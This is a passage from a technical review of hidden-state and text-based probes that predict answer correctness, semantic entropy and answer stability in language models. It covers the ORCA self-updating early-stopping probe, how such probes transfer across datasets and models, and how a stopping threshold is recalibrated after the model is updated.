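The accuracy probe had the same design and input but was trained to predict whether the answer was correct. Kossen and colleagues tested how well both probes detected wrong answers in four question-answering datasets, with models from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B.

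Within a dataset, the accuracy probe and the entropy probe performed about equally. The average difference in AUC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the accuracy probe to 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probe, depending on the model and answer length. On datasets that neither probe had trained on, the entropy probe had the higher AUC in every setting, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Computing semantic entropy directly from ten samples did better still, but takes far more compute.

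The paper describes the transfer test in two incompatible ways. In a figure caption, the probes are trained on all datasets except the one tested, but in the text they are trained on one dataset and tested on all the others. The second test is harder because a probe trained on only one dataset can more easily learn that dataset's quirks.

Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that uncertainty is a property of the model, so it should be easier to predict from hidden states than correctness, which depends on an external and sometimes noisy answer key. Their probes did predict entropy more accurately than they predicted correctness. The second is that an accuracy probe may learn from its training data which topics the model is good at, and these topics may be rare in other datasets. This explanation better fits the tie within datasets, because recognising topics would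 help the accuracy probe there and hurt it on new data.

Probes trained on entropy labels can also use shortcuts. The BioASQ dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers. A probe can do well there by recognising the format. The entropy probe's advantage in transfer was especially large on BioASQ, at least for Llama-2-7B.

A test with added context gave more reassuring results. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output also fell, although its training data contained no such passages.

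Even a perfect entropy probe would miss the confidently wrong answers that Phillips and colleagues later described, which limits what we can conclude from these results. The transfer test also measured only AUC, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another.

### ORCA, a probe that updates itself

Zhou and colleagues tested both labels on new benchmarks with reasoning traces and calibrated thresholds. Their method, ORCA, changes the probe's weights while it reads a trace. At step t, the probe takes the average φₜ of the step's last-layer hidden states and outputs

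sₜ = σ(Wₜ₋₁ · φₜ + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If sₜ reaches the threshold, the trace stops. Otherwise the probe adjusts its weights as if the correct output had been 0, by taking one gradient step on the squared error sₜ²:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − 2η sₜ²(1 − sₜ) φₜ

The learning rate η is 0.01. Suppose the probe outputs 0.60 at one step and, without an update, would also output 0.60 at the next. If the dot product of the two steps' hidden states is 100, the update lowers the second output to about 0.53. If the dot product is 0, the output stays at 0.60. The updates therefore lower the probe's output on reasoning similar to earlier steps in the trace, and the output rises mainly when something new happens. These updates don't use the correct answers. If the probe fails to detect when the answer settles, the updates will lower its output on the settled state too.

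Zhou and colleagues run the updates along each training trace, compare every output with the true label, and adjust the probe's starting weights so that the outputs are accurate after updating. The probe resets to these starting weights before each new question, so Learn then Test can be applied to the updating probe and its threshold as one fixed procedure. A second version passes the hidden states through learned projections before scoring and updating.

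The data consisted of 5,000 questions, mostly mathematics, split into 3,000 for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, and the probes read the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as it processed them. The new benchmarks were MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. The table shows results at a tolerated risk of 10%. The static probe is Wu and colleagues' design, whose weights stay fixed.

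| Label and probe | Steps saved, original questions | Error | Steps saved, average of new benchmarks | Error | Error on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, static | 38.0% | 10.5% | 26.7% | 7.6% | 27.0% |
| Correctness, updated | 47.5% | 11.0% | 42.2% | 11.6% | 30.0% |
| Correctness, updated with projections | 41.4% | 10.3% | 40.4% | 7.6% | 21.0% |
| Stability, static | 34.5% | 9.8% | 24.1% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
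| Stability, updated | 40.7% | 9.6% | 32.3% | 9.9% | 31.8% |
| Stability, updated with projections | 39.7% | 11.3% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 32.8% |

On GPQA, every probe exceeds the tolerated risk by a factor of two or three, whichever label it was trained on. The average over benchmarks hides this because it weights GPQA and MATH-500 equally, and on MATH-500 the updated correctness probe's error is only 2.3%. The Learn then Test guarantee doesn't extend to new benchmarks, and GPQA differs from the calibration questions in both subject and format.

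On MATH-500, by contrast, the static correctness probe's threshold was much too strict. The probe saved 24.8% of steps with an error of 0.8%, when 10% was allowed, so a lower threshold would have saved more. The updated probe saved 63.7%, but part of that difference may come from where the two thresholds fell.

It is also unclear how much the updates contribute. With ordinary training and no updates, the same linear probe saved only 23.9% of steps on the original questions. There is no comparison with a probe that keeps ORCA's starting weights but has the updates switched off, which would isolate their effect. In the version with projections, updates raised the savings of an untrained probe from 17.3% to 25.4%, so they help there. But changing the learning rate by a factor of 100 changed the main version's savings by less than half a percentage point, which is surprising if the updates account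 for most of the savings.

### Why ORCA and *Thought calibration* disagree

Wu and colleagues found that the stability probe saved more on new datasets and that the correctness probe was overconfident. Zhou and colleagues found that correctness labels saved more on both the original questions and the new benchmarks. Updating can't be the reason, because correctness labels also saved more with static probes (38.0% against 34.5% on the original questions, and 26.7% against 24.1% on the new benchmarks).

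More data could be one reason. Zhou and colleagues trained on six times as many questions and tested on 1,000 original questions instead of 50. Their updated correctness probe saved 38.5% of steps after training on 500 questions and 47.5% after training on 3,000. They don't report how savings change with the number of training questions for stability labels, so it isn't known whether the order would reverse with less data.

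The labels also differ less in the newer paper because they are cumulative. If the stability label works like the correctness label, it becomes 1 when the eventual answer first appears and stays at 1. In a trace that ends correctly, both labels would then become 1 at the same point, so they could disagree only on traces that end with a wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues remove most traces that end in a wrong answer from their evaluation. They exclude every question on which the model never produces a correct answer, reasoning that stopping early can't make the result worse. This leaves 902 of the 1,000 test questions. In the remaining traces that end in a wrong answer, the model found the correct answer and then abandoned it. Wu and colleagues keep unsolved questions in their test set.

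The exclusion seems to apply only to the correctness probes. Each AIME set has 30 questions, and the stability probes' reported error rates on these sets are multiples of 1/30, such as 0.033 and 0.067. The correctness probes' error rates are multiples of 1/20 on the 2024 and 2026 sets, and their only nonzero rate on the 2025 set is 0.056, or 1/18. If the exclusion does apply only to the correctness probes, the two kinds of probe were scored on different questions, and the steps that a correctness probe wastes on unsolved questions, as happened in Dong and colleagues' experiments, don't count against it.

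A worst-case estimate shows how much this could matter. Suppose the updated correctness probe saves nothing on the excluded questions.

| Questions | Correctness, as reported | Correctness, if it saves nothing on excluded questions | Stability, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test questions | 47.5% | 42.8% | 40.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.3% | 19.5% | 14.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.5% | 15.9% | 16.6% |
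| AIME 2026 | 19.8% | 13.2% | 15.4% |

The correctness probe's lead on the original questions could shrink from the reported 6.8 points to about 2, and the probe would lose its lead on two of the three competitions. These estimates are lower limits on its lead, since it probably stops some unsolved traces early.

In practice, nobody can remove the unsolved questions in advance, so Wu and colleagues' test set is closer to real use, but Zhou and colleagues' is large enough to give precise figures. To settle the matter, researchers would need to train both probes on the larger dataset, score them on all the questions and count the same kind of error for both.

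### Retraining a design and reusing a head

Zhou and colleagues also report results for other models, training a new probe for each, as Boppana and colleagues did. On QwQ-32B, the updated correctness probe saved 39.4% of steps, compared with 29.5% for the static probe. On Llama-3.3-70B, it saved 42.4%, compared with 35.4%. The results show that the design works on several models, but a trained head might still fail on a model it wasn't trained on.

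A hidden-state head consists of weights for particular coordinates, and nothing in training makes two models use the same coordinates for the same information. The number of coordinates can also differ. Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 numbers per hidden state and Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192, so a linear head for one can't take the other's states as input. Even with equal dimensions, a second model might use (0, 2) to represent what the first represents as (2, 0). A head with weights (1, 0) would give the first model's state a score of 2 and the second model's state a score of 0.

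Models trained from the same base share much of their coordinate system. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models trained from each, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out prompts from the training benchmark. A rotation of 30° preserves cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between the two groups along the old direction, which is usually enough to keep them apart. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for truthfulness probes moved from Mistral's base model to its instruction-tuned version.

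Further training can also make a probe less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, trained a probe to identify which of several words in the prompt belongs to a given name. During reinforcement learning, the unchanged probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at the later checkpoint reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined had hardly changed from their base models. The type of training alone therefore doesn't show whether a head will still work.

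How well a predictor transfers also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained predictors of benchmark performance on early checkpoints and tested them on later ones. One design kept an AUC of about 0.75 up to the final checkpoint, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

A linear map between the two models' hidden states can sometimes make a head trained on the old model work on the new one. Researchers fit the map by running both models on the same unlabeled text and finding the matrix and offset that best predict the old model's states from the new model's. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, such a map restored the probe's performance in all nine cases, while a rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a similar map to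 move probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million.

Maps between unrelated models work less well. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that they preserve performance only in the last one or two layers, and that how well they work depends on how compatible the models' tokenizers are. That might be enough for heads that read the last layer, as ORCA's do, but not for heads that read middle layers. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compared truthfulness probes for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The probes' weights had a correlation of 0.10, which rose to 0.31 after alignment, still lower than between models of the same family.

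Most of these tests used labels that don't depend on the model, such as whether a request is harmful, but the eventual answer can differ between models. A map fitted to reproduce the old model's states might also carry over information about the old model's answer, so the head could predict B when the new model will answer C. Anyone moving an eventual-answer head this way should test it on questions that the two models answer differently.

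### Heads that read text

A head that reads text can take any model's trace as input, so it avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates between models. Xiao and colleagues tested their correctness predictor on two models not used in its training.

| Model being predicted | Head | AUC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on eight other models | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.026 |
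| Qwen3-32B | Trained on eight other models | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained on Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.022 |

The general head does at least as well as the specific one on AUC and stays well calibrated. It also transfers more easily between models than between datasets. One reason is that a head trained on correctness labels can use what it has learned to assess whether an answer is true, which doesn't depend on the model that wrote the answer. An eventual-answer head that reads text would also run on any model's traces, but it would keep predicting the answers of the model it was trained on, and another model can continue the same unfinished text to a different answer.

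Predicting well from a trace's text takes a capable model. On Kirin's logic puzzles, a fine-tuned language model matched the hidden-state probe, but a simple word-frequency classifier had an AUC 0.12 lower.

### Does a model's own state predict it best?

If one model's hidden states predicted other models' answers as well as those models' own hidden states do, a single head on that model could monitor many models. In the two-model test by Kadavath and colleagues, described earlier, each model's own head had a modest advantage. Ashuach and colleagues summarise an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models did. This advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently extend to new kinds of task.

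Xiao and colleagues found no advantage for models predicting their own correctness. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer correctly. Each predicted the other's correctness about as well as its own. When the predictors could also see the response, Qwen was better at predicting both models, probably because it knew more of the answers.

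Questions that both models get right or both get wrong can hide an advantage of using a model's own hidden states in these tests. Ashuach and colleagues left such questions out and found an advantage for factual knowledge. It appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if the model were retrieving facts from memory. With those questions included, Gemma-2-9B's hidden states were the best outside predictor in 7 of 9 factual comparisons, which might have suggested that a stronger outside model makes a model's own states unnecessary.

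These results are about predicting whether an answer is correct, mostly from the question. A partial trace contains much more information than the question does about the answer the model will eventually give, so the results don't show how large the advantage would be for an eventual-answer head.

### After the model is updated

Updating the model can change any of its answers but not the answer key. The table lists what is still usable for each label after an update.

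| Label | Still usable | Must be remade |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the reference answer | The key | Nothing in the label |
| Correctness of the current answer | The key | Forced answers and their grades |
| Correctness of the eventual answer | The key | Finished traces and their grades |
| Continuation value | The key | Sampled continuations and their grades |
| Identity of the eventual answer | Nothing | Finished traces |
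| Stability | Nothing | Finished traces and forced answers |
| Semantic entropy | Nothing | Sampled answers |

Moving a head that reads hidden states to a new model requires computing new hidden states for every prefix, whether the head is trained on the model's eventual answer or the correct answer. The new model can compute them from the old model's traces, but it might never have generated those traces itself.

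Eventual-answer labels from an old model can seem more accurate for a new model than they are. Suppose the old model was right on 80 of 100 questions and the new one is right on 90, because it corrects 12 errors, makes 2 new ones and gives the same wrong answers on the other 8. The old labels then match the new model's answers on 86 questions. But they match on only 8 of the 22 questions that at least one of the models gets wrong, and these are the questions that distinguish an eventual-answer head from a ground-truth head.

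The stopping threshold also needs recalibrating, even if the head still ranks prefixes well. Zhou and colleagues note that their guarantee requires the calibration traces and the deployed traces to come from the same procedure. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces they used, so their thresholds would need recalibrating before use on traces that Qwen writes itself. The new calibration set doesn't have to be large. With 100 questions, their updated correctness probe saved 39.6% of steps with an error of 9.1%. With only 50, the threshold became much stricter, and the savings fell to 12.5%.
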